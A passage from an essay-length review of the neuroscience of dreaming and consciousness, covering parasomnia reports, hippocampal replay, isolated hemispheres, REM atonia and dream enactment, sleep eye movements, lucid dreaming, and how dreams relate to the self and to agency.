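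People who sleepwalk or have related disorders sometimes report an experience after an episode and sometimes don't. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, interviewed people immediately after such episodes. In 56% of cases people described an experience, in 25% they thought they had had one but couldn't recall its content, and in 19% they reported nothing. Before reports of experience, the back of the brain was more active while the front showed large slow waves, much as in NREM dreaming. Siclari co-wrote the study, so other laboratories still need to replicate it. If some of the reports of no experience are accurate, a sleeping person can produce fairly complicated behaviour without consciousness, but here too the person may have forgotten the experience.

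People can also dream under anaesthesia, but there is even less evidence on whether the same pattern appears then. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a 2026 review, found only seven studies of brain activity during these dreams.

Even if the hot zone proves reliable, activity there might not be enough for consciousness. Lampros Perogamvros, one of Siclari's co-authors, told The Scientist (*Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*) that the study showed that a restricted posterior region supports consciousness, not a broad network that includes the frontal lobes. Robert Stickgold, a sleep researcher who had worked with Hobson, thought this went too far and compared it to explaining how a person signs their name by pointing to the thumb and index finger. Comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep shows what changes when experience appears, but consciousness may also depend on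 something common to both states, which the comparison would miss.

### Does the brain ever generate a world without experience?

During slow waves in dreamless sleep, large groups of neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts communication between areas of the cortex. A brain in this state may lack experience because it isn't generating a world, so dreamless sleep is probably not a counterexample to the claim that generating a world is enough for consciousness. A counterexample would be a brain that produces detailed, organised content but has no experience of it. REM sleep before birth might be an example, if Hobson was right that it initially lacks awareness, but a fetus can't report whether it experiences anything.

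Hippocampal replay is a more accessible candidate. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, which each fire when an animal is in a particular place. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Albert Lee and Wilson later found sequences in NREM sleep in which the cells fired in the order the rat had passed through their places on a track, but about twenty times faster. The sleeping brain was therefore generating content, at least in the minimal sense of reproducing a route.

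Researchers often treat replay as unconscious. It happens during NREM sleep, when experience is less certain, and replaying a whole run takes only a fraction of a second. It also happens when awake rats pause, so it is not limited to dreaming. But none of this shows that the rat does not experience the route during replay. People woken from deep NREM sleep quite often report experiences, and rats can't report whether they had any.

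Human evidence suggests that some dreamlike imagery doesn't depend on normal replay. In 2000, Stickgold and colleagues asked people who had played the computer game Tetris what they saw as they fell asleep. Some patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus described falling blocks, although they couldn't remember playing the game, so the images didn't require an intact hippocampus. This weakens the link between replay and dreaming, but it leaves open whether replay in a healthy hippocampus comes with an experience of its own. To test this, researchers could wake patients who already have electrodes in the hippocampus immediately after a burst of replay and compare their reports with those from other moments, though the patients might forget an experience that lasted a tenth of a second.

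So we only infer that replay happens without experience, and from weaker evidence than we have for dreamless sleep. If the inference is right, it refutes the claim that all organised content in a brain is conscious. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a whole world generated by a brain is always conscious, because replay may be only a sequence of places, without the colours, sounds and other things that make up a scene.

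### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), ask whether consciousness could survive in a brain, or part of one, that is completely cut off from the body and the world. They define an island of awareness as a conscious stream that isn't shaped by sensory input from the body or the world and can't be expressed through movement. Dreamers don't qualify, because their isolation is only partial and ends when they wake.

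Some patients come closer to complete isolation than dreamers do. Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can in severe cases paralyse a person completely and block much of the input from several senses. The patient may be so unresponsive that doctors could mistake them for brain-dead. Many recover with confused or missing memories, but some remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. Like dreamers, they can report the experience only from memory. But their isolation comes from nerve damage, whereas sleep only holds back the nerves' signals. These cases strengthen Revonsuo's claim that consciousness doesn't require current exchange with the world, although some sensory input remains.

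One of the three possible islands that Bayne and colleagues discuss is a brain kept alive outside the skull. Vrselja and colleagues restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death, but found no brain-wide activity, possibly because their solution contained a drug that suppresses neural activity. Another possible island is a cerebral organoid, a small structure grown from stem cells that resembles parts of a developing brain. Some organoids produce complex electrical waves, but nobody knows whether any have experiences. In both cases, researchers assume that there is no experience. This assumption is reasonable for the pig brains in that experiment, but less secure for more developed organoids.

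The third candidate is a human brain hemisphere isolated by hemispherotomy, an operation performed mainly on children with severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. Surgeons cut the damaged hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The child can still speak, feel and move using the connected hemisphere. Since one hemisphere with its normal connections is enough for consciousness, the isolated one might conceivably also have experiences, which the child could never report.

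### The isolated hemisphere

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery that disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. After the operation, large slow waves appeared over the isolated cortex, and they were still there at follow-up between about six months and three years later. The EEG over the connected side continued to look awake.

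The researchers also measured how steeply EEG signal strength falls from slow to fast frequencies. The fall is typically steeper in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in waking. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the damaged side of the brain had values between those of waking and light N1 sleep before surgery, and between those of N2 and N3 sleep afterwards. So part of an awake child's brain was in a state resembling deep sleep, although its slow waves were smaller and longer than in ordinary sleep and it had no sleep spindles, which depend on the thalamus.

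Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional support for absent or reduced awareness. Their caution is right, because slow waves do not prove unconsciousness. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have strong slow waves while awake and conscious, and people sometimes report dreams from deep sleep. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area of cortex that is more active than its surroundings.

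Brain scans seem at first to suggest the opposite. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports organised networks in the isolated hemisphere of two children. A computer program classed the hemisphere's activity as similar to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show only limited signs of awareness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after surgery, eight of whom had usable data from the isolated side. The study examined the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember, daydream or think about themselves. Activity in the network's main regions still rose and fell together, but the normal opposition between this network and other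 parts of the cortex was significantly weaker.

Bauer and colleagues describe default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and conclude only that the isolated hemisphere meets one necessary condition. Default-mode activity may not even be necessary, since Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences. They also note that such networks can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma. The two sets of results are compatible because an isolated hemisphere could keep its network while slow waves prevent the more complex activity that consciousness seems to need.

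If the isolated cortex is unconscious, its state is probably closer to dreamless sleep than to that of a brain that generates a world without experiencing it. The finding suggests that a large piece of human cortex doesn't start dreaming when it loses its connections. The connected hemisphere showed no comparable slowing, although it had also lost its links to the other side. It kept its links to the thalamus and brainstem, so the loss of input from these deeper structures is the likely cause of the slow waves. A dreaming brain still has that input, so it is a poor model of a cortex running by itself.

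It isn't clear whether the deeper structures only switch the cortex into the right state or are part of what makes experience possible. Bayne and colleagues compare the first possibility to lightning starting a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. If the brainstem only switches the cortex into the right state, artificial stimulation might replace it and perhaps make an isolated hemisphere conscious. If the brainstem is part of the basis of consciousness, stimulating the cortex would not be enough.

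A more sensitive test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. Bayne and colleagues discuss this measure, called the perturbational complexity index, and Bauer and colleagues recommend it. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object that researchers established such measures by comparing them with other signs of consciousness in people and animals. An isolated hemisphere shows no such signs, so it is hard to know what value would indicate experience. The objection is strongest for organoids, which have never been part of a conscious brain. A hemisphere at least developed in one, so a highly complex response from it would be a good reason to suspect a second, unnoticed stream of experience.

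## How much action is left in a dreaming brain

The cortex of a dreaming person, unlike an isolated hemisphere, is still connected to the brainstem and spinal cord. Because muscle atonia acts near the end of the path to the muscles, a sleeper's stillness doesn't show what the brain is sending down that path. Hobson thought it was sending commands to move, and he described the movements as "commanded but inhibited". Researchers have tested this idea by studying patients and animals whose inhibition fails, and the eyes, which keep moving even in healthy sleepers.

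### From the motor cortex to the muscle

When an awake person kicks a ball, cells in the motor cortex send signals to the spinal cord, some directly and some through movement centres in the brainstem. There they reach motor neurons, whose fibres run to the leg muscles. A motor neuron adds up the excitation and inhibition it receives and fires only if the total reaches a threshold. The muscle doesn't contract unless its motor neurons fire.

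REM sleep adds strong inhibition at this last stage. *Parkinson's Disease and Sleep/Wake Disturbances* traces this inhibition to the sublaterodorsal nucleus, a small group of brainstem cells that are most active during REM sleep. Some send fibres to the medulla and to the part of the spinal cord that contains the motor neurons. Artificially activating the region produces both atonia and an EEG like that of REM sleep. Outside REM sleep, other brainstem cells inhibit the nucleus, which also inhibits them. This mutual inhibition tends to make the brain switch into or out of REM sleep abruptly rather than gradually.

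A command to kick could therefore travel from the motor cortex to the spinal cord without moving the leg, because the motor neurons that receive it would be too far below their threshold to fire.

Some movement remains during REM sleep. Mota-Rolim (2020), in *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming*, notes that its atonia spares the eye muscles. Their motor neurons are in the brainstem, not the spinal cord. The diaphragm also keeps working, so the sleeper goes on breathing, although other muscles that help with breathing relax. A strong burst of excitation can briefly overcome the inhibition and make a finger or foot twitch. We can learn little about dreaming from breathing, because it also continues in dreamless sleep, but we might learn more from eye movements and twitches.

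### When the block fails

In 1965, Michel Jouvet and his colleague Delorme damaged both sides of the brainstem in cats, near a cluster of cells called the locus coeruleus. The cats still had REM sleep, but instead of lying limp during it, they leapt up and chased and fought things that weren't there. Jouvet's group called this behaviour "oneiric", from the Greek word for dream, although cats can't report whether they were dreaming.

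People can act out their dreams when the atonia of REM sleep partly or wholly fails. Carlos Schenck, Mark Mahowald and colleagues identified this condition, REM sleep behaviour disorder, in 1986. Mahowald and Schenck (2015), in *REM sleep behaviour disorder*, point out that Jouvet's experiments on cats had predicted it. *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of states that mix sleep and waking, describes patients who move with their eyes closed, absorbed in a dream and unaware of the bedroom. Their dreams often involve hostile people or animals, and they fight to defend themselves or someone they love.

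According to *Awake or Sleeping?*, the dreams that patients report closely match their behaviour on video. The match is less clear when all their movements are counted. *Restricted truncal sagittal movements of rapid eye movement behaviour disorder* analyses 675 movements and classes nearly three quarters of them as simple. A simple movement, such as a jerk of the foot, could go with almost any dream. Only about 20% of the events were recognisable re-enactments of a dream, though a re-enacted fight with an intruder makes a more memorable case report. Patients mostly used their arms, and only four of the movements bent the trunk, as sitting up would.

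Some patients act out dreamlike scenes in their sleep but say they never remember a dream. *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) interprets this as a sign that they dream and forget. But they might produce organised behaviour without any experience, and a video of them sleeping would look the same in either case.

Even when a movement matches a dream, the dream may not have caused it. Blumberg and Plumeau (2015), in *A new view of “dream enactment” in REM sleep behavior disorder*, propose that feedback from moving limbs is an important influence on what people dream. If a leg jerks at random, the sleeping brain may sense the movement and produce a dream of kicking someone. The pressure-cuff experiments make this plausible, since they show that sensations from a leg can enter a dream. But the explanation works better for a jerk than for someone reaching out, grasping an invisible object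 and lifting it, because random twitches would rarely produce those movements in that order.

It is also unclear how much these cases reveal about healthy sleepers, because damage that removes the block might also add movement signals. According to a historical article in *Sleep* (2018), Jouvet and Delorme's cats also moved their paws and whiskers excessively in NREM sleep, when PGO waves frequently intruded. Jouvet and Delorme attributed the cats' behaviour to this extra activity as well as to the loss of atonia. The rats that Valencia Garcia and colleagues studied are better evidence, because they moved violently after losing only the inhibitory neurons in the medulla. This damage was close to the end of the path to the muscles, so it probably released commands that the brain was already sending.

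### Clenching a dreamed hand

Researchers can study lucid dreamers to look for movement commands in people whose atonia is intact. In 2011, Martin Dresler and colleagues asked trained lucid dreamers to clench one hand in their dream, signal with their eyes, and then clench the other. The eye signals marked when to look for changes in the brain recordings. With each dreamed clench, the sensorimotor cortex on the side opposite the hand became more active, as it does with a real clench.

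Very few people managed this in a laboratory, and Dresler and colleagues called the findings preliminary. Activity in the sensorimotor cortex also doesn't prove that the brain sent a command to the spinal cord, since the region can become active when an awake person only imagines moving. The faint forearm twitches that other experimenters have recorded during dreamed movements are more direct evidence, because a muscle doesn't usually twitch unless a signal reaches it.

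The people in both kinds of experiment knew they were dreaming and were following instructions. Someone who waves to a friend in an ordinary dream may well send the same command, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Do the eyes follow the dream?

Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman first described rapid eye movements during sleep in 1953. According to *A New Test for an Old Theory About Dreams* (Yong, 2022), Kleitman suggested that these movements might show where the dreamer was looking. This idea became known as the scanning hypothesis.

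Researchers first tested whether sleepers' eye movements match their gaze in the dream by waking them after an eye movement and asking what they had been looking at. In early studies, the direction of the eyes matched the dream in 70 to 80% of cases. Two later studies found a match in only 9 to 32%, which Mota-Rolim describes as below chance. *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness* (2018) suggests that the results are inconsistent because dreamers may not know where they looked. Even when awake, people choose most of what they look at automatically.

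Laurène Leclair-Visonneau, Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues got around this problem in 2010 by recording patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder and comparing their eye movements with what their bodies were doing. They got the idea from the former smoker who seemed to mistake his finger sensor for a cigarette. As the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2012) reports, they studied 56 patients over one or two nights and found that eye movements tended to begin when behaviours did. Nineteen behaviours had an obvious goal, such as climbing a ladder, and the eye movements matched the action in about 90% of them. Scientific American's *Night sight* describes one patient who glanced over his shoulder while running from imaginary lions.

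This makes it unlikely that the eyes always move at random. But 80% of the eye movements occurred without any action, so the 19 behaviours are a small and unusual sample. In *Eye movement patterns correlate with overt emotional behaviours* (2022), Maranci, Nigam and colleagues later studied 20 patients and found no eye movements during about 60% of the patients' behaviours.

The match also doesn't show that the eyes were following an image. When an awake person reaches for a glass on the right, the brain usually turns the eyes and head to the right too. A sleeping brain could send the same commands without producing an image of a glass.

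Some eye movements in sleep almost certainly don't follow an image. People born blind move their eyes in sleep, although they don't report visual dreams. Fetuses do too, and *Phasic REM* mentions an infant who did despite having hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing. In monkeys, the two eyes sometimes move in different directions, which would make it hard to look at any one thing. These cases show that the brainstem can move the eyes without a dreamed scene, but other eye movements might still follow one.

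In LaBerge's experiment, lucid dreamers' eyes moved smoothly as they watched a dreamed object. This is the best evidence that a dreamed scene can guide the eyes at least some of the time, though these dreamers were watching the object on purpose.

### Neurons that respond as if to a new view

In *Single-neuron activity and eye movements during human REM sleep and awake vision*, Andrillon, Nir and colleagues (2015) studied brain activity around each eye movement. They worked with 19 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in their brains for medical reasons, and recorded 13 of them overnight. They focused on the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and connects what people see with what they remember.

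About 18% of the neurons there changed their firing around eye movements in REM sleep. On average, their firing dropped by 11% about 200 milliseconds before an eye movement and rose to 17% above its usual level about 250 milliseconds after it. When the patients were awake, the drop was 7% and the rise was 22%. Firing in the region also rose when awake patients kept their eyes still and a picture appeared. Andrillon and colleagues selected these neurons for showing this pattern, but they found significantly fewer such neurons around random moments.

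Andrillon and colleagues tested whether the increase was only an effect of corollary discharge, the copy of the movement command that goes to sensory areas. They compared periods when awake patients watched television or talked to their families with periods when they lay in a dark room with their eyes open. The brain commands eye movements in both situations, but it gets a new view only in the light. Firing rose significantly after eye movements in the light but not in the dark. In REM sleep, then, these neurons fire as if the eyes had landed on something new, even though the sleeper's eyelids are closed.

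The comparison is less conclusive than it sounds because Andrillon and colleagues had only 140 eye movements from the dark periods, and failing to find an increase doesn't show that there was none. They did find a direct difference between light and dark in the slower electrical signals from the same region, which supports their interpretation. But they collected no dream reports, so they couldn't check whether a neuron's response was related to what a patient was dreaming. They also suggest that an eye movement may simply reset attention and prepare the brain for what comes next.

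### The sleeping mouse's compass

Mice have head-direction cells, neurons that each fire most when the mouse faces a particular direction. During REM sleep, these cells remain active as if the animal were still turning. In *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, Senzai and Scanziani (2022) used these cells to work out which direction a sleeping mouse's brain represented the animal as facing.

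The researchers recorded 30 to 72 head-direction cells in each of six mice and trained a program to read each animal's heading from them as the animal explored an arena. The program was off by only about 10 degrees on average. Small head-mounted cameras filmed the eyes, which mice often leave partly open during sleep. When the mice were awake, about 95% of rapid eye movements went in the same direction as the head turn that the program detected. In REM sleep the head stayed still, but the heading that the program read from the cells still changed. When the eyes moved after a pause of at least 400 milliseconds, they tended to move in the same direction as that change, and larger eye movements went with larger changes in heading.

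This result comes from 330 of the 6,689 eye movements that Senzai and Scanziani recorded in REM sleep. Most of the others followed soon after another eye movement, and these generally went against the virtual turn and brought the eyes back towards the centre. In an awake mouse, reflexes that respond to the turning head and the shifting view return the eyes to the centre. The sleeping mouse has no turning head or shifting view to respond to, so its brain may be producing the return movements itself as part of the same virtual turn.

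Scanziani told Yong that the mice were certainly exploring the environment in their dreams. Sara Aton, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, replied that head and eye movements are so closely linked in waking that nobody should expect them to separate during sleep. Mark Blumberg called the connection with dreams "gratuitous". The experiment shows that a sleeping brain can coordinate eye movements with its sense of which way the animal is facing, which would be surprising if the eyes were moving at random. Aton and Blumberg are right that it doesn't show whether a mouse experiences anything. It also doesn't show whether the brain was also sending commands to move the neck, because the compass cells represent a heading and don't command the head to turn.

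### Do eye movements help to make the dream?

Commands to the eyes may in turn shape what the dreamer sees. When a person moves their eyes, the image slides across the retina but the world seems to stay still. If they press gently on an eyeball instead, the world seems to move. Hermann von Helmholtz explained the difference in the nineteenth century by proposing that the brain uses a copy of its own commands to allow for the eye's movement. When a finger moves the eye, there is no such command, so the brain doesn't correct for the movement.

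PGO waves may be copies of this kind. According to *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness*, certain brainstem neurons fire in bursts before both the PGO waves and eye movements towards the side the neurons are on. This fits Hobson's idea that the sleeping brain makes sense of the waves by supplying something to see.

Ogawa, Nittono and Hori (2005), in *Brain Potentials Before and After Rapid Eye Movements*, found some support for this idea in scalp recordings. When awake people move their eyes, the recordings show a change beforehand, as the brain prepares, and a response over the visual areas afterwards. In REM sleep, Ogawa and colleagues found the response but no sign of preparation. They suggest that REM eye movements start without planning and may then trigger dream images.

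The same results could fit scanning. *fMRI Evidence for Default Mode Network Deactivation Associated with Rapid Eye Movements* reports that eye movements in REM sleep activate the circuits that control them in waking, and interprets them as reflexive glances around the dream scene. A glance at something that has just appeared may need little preparation. The neuronal recordings by Andrillon and colleagues don't distinguish between the views either, because both predict a response after an eye movement. On the scanning view, the eyes move and the dreamer then sees whatever they land on.

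Another possibility is that the brainstem drives the eyes and the imagery at the same time, without either causing the other. Physiology News notes that PGO waves and muscle twitches both coincide with bursts of eye movements, as they would if a single source triggered all three. Each explanation could be right at different moments. A burst in the brainstem might turn the eyes to the left and lead the brain to imagine a dog there, and the eyes might then follow the dog as it runs away. In every case, the brain sends real commands to the eyes, but those commands respond to the dream only if the dreamed scene guides them.

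### Twitches that teach the brain about its body

Blumberg thinks researchers have been too quick to interpret sleep movements as signs of dreaming. He argues that the brain uses REM sleep to test the body. It sends a signal to a muscle, the limb twitches, and the brain learns from the resulting sensations how that part of the body works. This is easier when the rest of the body is still, because fewer other movements produce sensations at the same time.

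*Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* describes the path of a twitch in a newborn rat. The signal starts in the red nucleus, a movement centre in the brainstem, and travels to motor neurons in the spinal cord. When the limb moves, sensory signals return through a relay in the medulla to other areas, including the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. At first, the brain responds more to this feedback than to feedback from waking movements. *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* reports that neurons in the motor cortex of rats 8 to 10 days old responded strongly to twitches but were silent after waking movements. They began responding to waking movements at 11 days.

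A more recent experiment tested whether signals connected with twitches are necessary for normal development. Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025), in *A transient feature of the inferior olive supports the development*, studied the inferior olive, part of the brainstem that sends copies of twitch commands to the cerebellum. They chemically cut this connection in some rats at 12 days old and in others at 19 days. When the rats were 20 days old, the researchers looked for signs that the cerebellum had formed an internal model that could predict the sensations a movement would produce. The model was severely disrupted in the rats whose connection was cut at 12 days but not in those whose connection was cut at 19. Both groups had the same damage, so the difference suggests that these signals matter while the model is developing. But the damage also removed any other signals the connection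 carried, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the twitches.

Blumberg's theory explains some things that the dream interpretation doesn't. Newborns spend the most time in REM sleep, and they also have the most to learn about their bodies. Blumberg asks why, if twitches came from dreams, newborns would twitch so much when they have so little to dream about. *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* reports that human infants between three and six months old increasingly twitch in NREM sleep too.

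But if Blumberg is right, sleepers are less passive, because an infant's brain in REM sleep issues commands that move a limb and learns from the result. He disagrees with the dream interpretation about why the limb moves. His theory works less well for adults, whose brains already have a detailed model of the body. It gives no particular reason why a lucid dreamer's forearm should twitch just when they dream of moving it.

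### How passive ordinary dreamers are

Ordinary dreamers have almost no effect on the world. Their eyes move, but behind closed lids, so looking left brings nothing new into view. A twitching hand sends some feedback to the brain but rarely changes anything in the room.

The dreaming brain commands the eyes in REM sleep, and cases of failed atonia make it likely that it often commands the limbs too. This doesn't show that every dream comes with movement commands. Andrillon and colleagues note that about 80% of REM sleep passes without rapid eye movements, and that people have visual dreams during those periods and in NREM sleep. A single dream without movement commands would show that consciousness doesn't require them. To find one, researchers would need to record from the motor areas of the cortex and brainstem, see no commands, and then wake the sleeper and get a dream report. An absence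 of eye movements isn't enough, because the brain could be sending blocked commands to the legs.

These recordings don't show whether dreamers feel a sense of agency. A brain can issue a motor command without the person feeling responsible for it, and a dreamer may feel responsible for a movement that began as a random burst of activity in the brainstem.

Lucid dreamers can select among possible actions, since some chose the right answers to sums. It is harder to tell whether ordinary dreamers can. *Differential motor signatures in isolated and narcolepsy-related REM sleep behaviour disorder* cites earlier work suggesting that patients' movements are structured simulations of defensive actions rather than random. Someone who raises their arms against a dreamed attacker seems to be doing what the situation requires. But the movement could also be a fixed pattern that the brainstem sets off,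 with the attacker added to the dream afterwards.

Brain scans give a small reason to doubt that patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder select actions in the usual way during episodes. Mayer, Bitterlich and colleagues (2015), in *Ictal SPECT in patients with rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder*, scanned four patients and found activity during episodes in the cortex, cerebellum and brainstem, but not in the basal ganglia. Many neuroscientists think the basal ganglia help to choose between competing actions in waking. Four patients are too few to establish that this choice is missing, and a scan can miss activity that is there. A better test would be to look for episodes in which the sleeper's movements change to suit a change in the dream, such as an attacker moving from the left to the right. Researchers could record the patients' movements and ask them on waking what they were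 responding to.

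## Whether dreaming needs a self or a history of action

If consciousness depended on a sense of agency or a history of action, dreams would be a poor precedent for a system that had neither. Researchers have asked dreamers how much they choose in their dreams and looked for dreams with little or no self in them. They have also studied children, who have acted less than most adults, and people born paralysed, who dream about some movements they have never made.

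### How much dreamers choose

In ordinary dreams people run, argue and search for things, and feel that they are the ones doing it, but they rarely weigh alternatives. Someone who dreams of being late for an exam will probably run for the building without thinking to call or remembering that they left school years ago.

Dresler, Eibl and colleagues (2014), in *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*, measured the difference that lucidity makes. They gave ten experienced lucid dreamers a questionnaire about forming intentions and carrying them out. Participants filled it in after an ordinary dream, after a lucid dream and at the end of a normal day, and rated each statement from 1 (not at all true of them) to 4 (wholly true). These are some of the average scores:

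| Scale | Awake | Lucid dream | Ordinary dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting freely | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| Planning | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Carrying out intentions | 2.43 | 3.43 | 2.49 |
| Concentration | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Average of all six scales | 2.93 | 2.85 | 2.47 |

Participants felt less free in ordinary dreams, but their scores were well above the bottom of the scale, and they thought they carried out their intentions about as well as when awake. Planning was missing from both ordinary and lucid dreams. Dresler and colleagues suggest that lucid dreamers don't need to plan because they know that no obstacle is real. For example, a dreamer who wants to be on the roof can fly there.

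The sample was small, and the ten participants had about two lucid dreams a week, so their ordinary dreams may not be typical. They also rated each state in general, using their latest dream as a reminder, so the scores may partly reflect what they believe dreams are like. The concentration scores surprised the researchers, who had expected ordinary dreamers to be more distractible and do not explain the result.

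Most people never get much practice at controlling dreams. BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming* quotes neuroscientist Benjamin Baird's estimate that about one person in 1,000 has lucid dreams regularly without training, and adds that active control is rarer than awareness of dreaming. Lucid dreamers often fail to do what they intended. *Lucid Dreaming Brain Network Based on Tholey’s 7 Klartraum Criteria* cites a study in which they remembered their intentions half the time and carried out half of those they remembered, or about one in four overall.

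Even a successful action may not have the expected result. Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues, in *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, asked lucid dreamers to open and close their eyes within the dream and report what happened by sniffing in prearranged patterns. Eleven people sent 150 signals during REM sleep. When they closed their dreamed eyes, the scene faded only about half the time. One participant closed their dreamed eyes several times and went on seeing exactly the same thing.

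For someone awake, closing the eyes always removes the view, and O'Regan and Noë argue that rules like this make an experience visual. The participant in the company building had a visual experience that broke the rule. O'Regan and Noë could reply that the dreamer still knew the rule, but this experiment suggests that the dreaming brain applies it unreliably.

### The frontal lobes and lucidity

The usual explanation for poor planning in dreams is that part of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people reason and pursue goals, is less active in REM sleep. If so, that region should become more active when a dreamer becomes lucid. Dresler and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study that found this increase, and EEG recordings that showed more gamma activity (fast waves, here about 40 cycles per second) over the frontal lobes. According to *Awake or Sleeping?*, the gamma result led Ursula Voss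 and colleagues to propose that lucid dreaming is a mixture of waking and REM sleep.

The gamma result now looks like a measurement error. The eyes produce a small electrical spike just before each rapid movement, and electrodes at the front of the head pick it up. Lucid dreamers move their eyes more than ordinary dreamers. *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming* (Demirel, Gott and colleagues, 2024) cites a later study which found that these spikes could account for the extra frontal activity.

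Demirel and colleagues then removed the spikes from 44 recordings of 26 people, pooled from several laboratories, and found few reliable differences on the scalp between lucid and ordinary REM sleep. When they estimated where in the brain the signals came from, fast activity was stronger in the left temporal lobe during lucid dreams, and activity at 12 to 30 cycles per second was weaker in right central and parietal areas. They suggest that the stronger temporal activity reflects putting the insight "I'm dreaming" into words. This is a guess, because they began without specific hypotheses and one participant supplied thirteen of the nights. The best-supported finding is that slow waves are weaker in lucid dreams, which two separate studies found, but this may just mean that lucid dreamers are sleeping less deeply.

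Electrical spikes from the eyes wouldn't affect the brain scans, so the frontal lobes may still be important for lucidity. But the evidence is weaker than it was when Hobson, Hong and Friston relied on Voss's recordings in 2014. The argument about consciousness doesn't depend heavily on the outcome, because ordinary dreamers plan badly and still have vivid experiences, whether or not low frontal activity is the reason. If it is the reason, then people can also have vivid experiences without much of the activity that supports planning.

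### Dreams with hardly any self

Some dreams contain very little of a self that could choose anything, but *Locating the dream self in the dream world* notes that the vast majority of dream reports include a self, though not always the waking one. People dream that they are younger, have a different job or gender, or are an animal. A dreamer may become several characters during a dream, but experiences only one at a time as themselves.

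A dreamer who only watches still has a point of view, as Hobson did in his dream about the executions. Some people woken from N2 or N3 sleep describe static dreams, in which nothing moves but the dreamer can still be present in the scene.

The dreamed body is often vague, with little touch or pain, though *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self in waking* finds such sensations more often in people who tend to feel detached from themselves while awake. Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025), in *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, provide a rough measure of how often people fail to notice their dreamed body. For an average of about 36% of their dreams, 1,533 people who lost a limb as adults couldn't remember whether their body had been intact, although they had more reason than most to notice. People can forget what their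 body looked like in a dream where they had one, so bodiless dreams are probably much rarer.

In a bodiless dream the dreamer is still somewhere, and things appear nearer or further away from that place. Windt considers this experience of being located in a here and now the simplest kind of self. A report that mentions no self, such as "an empty street in the rain", is harder to interpret. The dreamer may have been standing in the street and not thought it worth mentioning. The street must also have appeared from a certain place, but that isn't enough for a self, because a photograph also shows a street from a certain place without involving any feeling of being there.

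To find out, an experimenter would have to ask whether the sleeper felt present in the street or only pictured it. The isolated images that people often report from N2 sleep would be a good place to start. If some sleepers said they had only pictured the street, Windt could reply that they weren't dreaming, since her definition requires a sense of being there. So we can't use her definition to determine whether every experience during sleep has a self. The reports show that a conscious dreamer can lack a body, make no movement and deliberate very little, but not that experience can exist without any point of view.

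### Children's first dreams

Adults who report bodiless dreams have all spent decades in a body. David Foulkes studied dreamers with less of this experience by waking children during the night in a sleep laboratory. The youngest, who were preschoolers, seldom reported dreams, and those they did report were usually static scenes in which they did nothing. Dreams in which the child took an active part became common only later in childhood.

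If the reports are accurate, young children can experience a dreamed scene before they take an active part in one, which supports the idea that dreaming doesn't require felt agency. But they also show that a history of action isn't enough to produce rich dreams, since four-year-olds don't yet have them despite years of running, climbing and grabbing things. Something else must also develop before a brain can turn that experience into a dreamed world. The reports are hard to reconcile with Hobson's protoself, the imaginary agent he thought REM sleep creates before birth, because such an agent should already be active in young children's dreams.

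The main objection to Foulkes is that young children are bad at reporting dreams. A child woken at night may have forgotten the dream, lack the words for it or not understand what the adult wants to know. "There was a dog" might be all the child can report of a dream about a long chase. Foulkes replied that the children who reported more dreams were better at spatial puzzles, not at language. This answers the worry about vocabulary better than the worry about forgetting, because a child who is good at picturing scenes may also be better at remembering one while waking up. The reports could therefore be static because young children's dreams are static or because the children forget the rest as they wake.

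### Walking in a dream without ever having walked

People born paraplegic are more informative in one respect, because many have never walked and, as adults, they can describe their dreams. *Paraplegics walk in their dreams* (Jarrett, 2011) reports a study in which Marie-Thérèse Saurat and colleagues asked 15 paraplegic people to keep dream diaries for six weeks. All five who had been paraplegic since birth had at least one dream in which they moved their legs, as did nine of the other ten. One of the five, a 22-year-old, dreamed of walking to a nightclub to go dancing.

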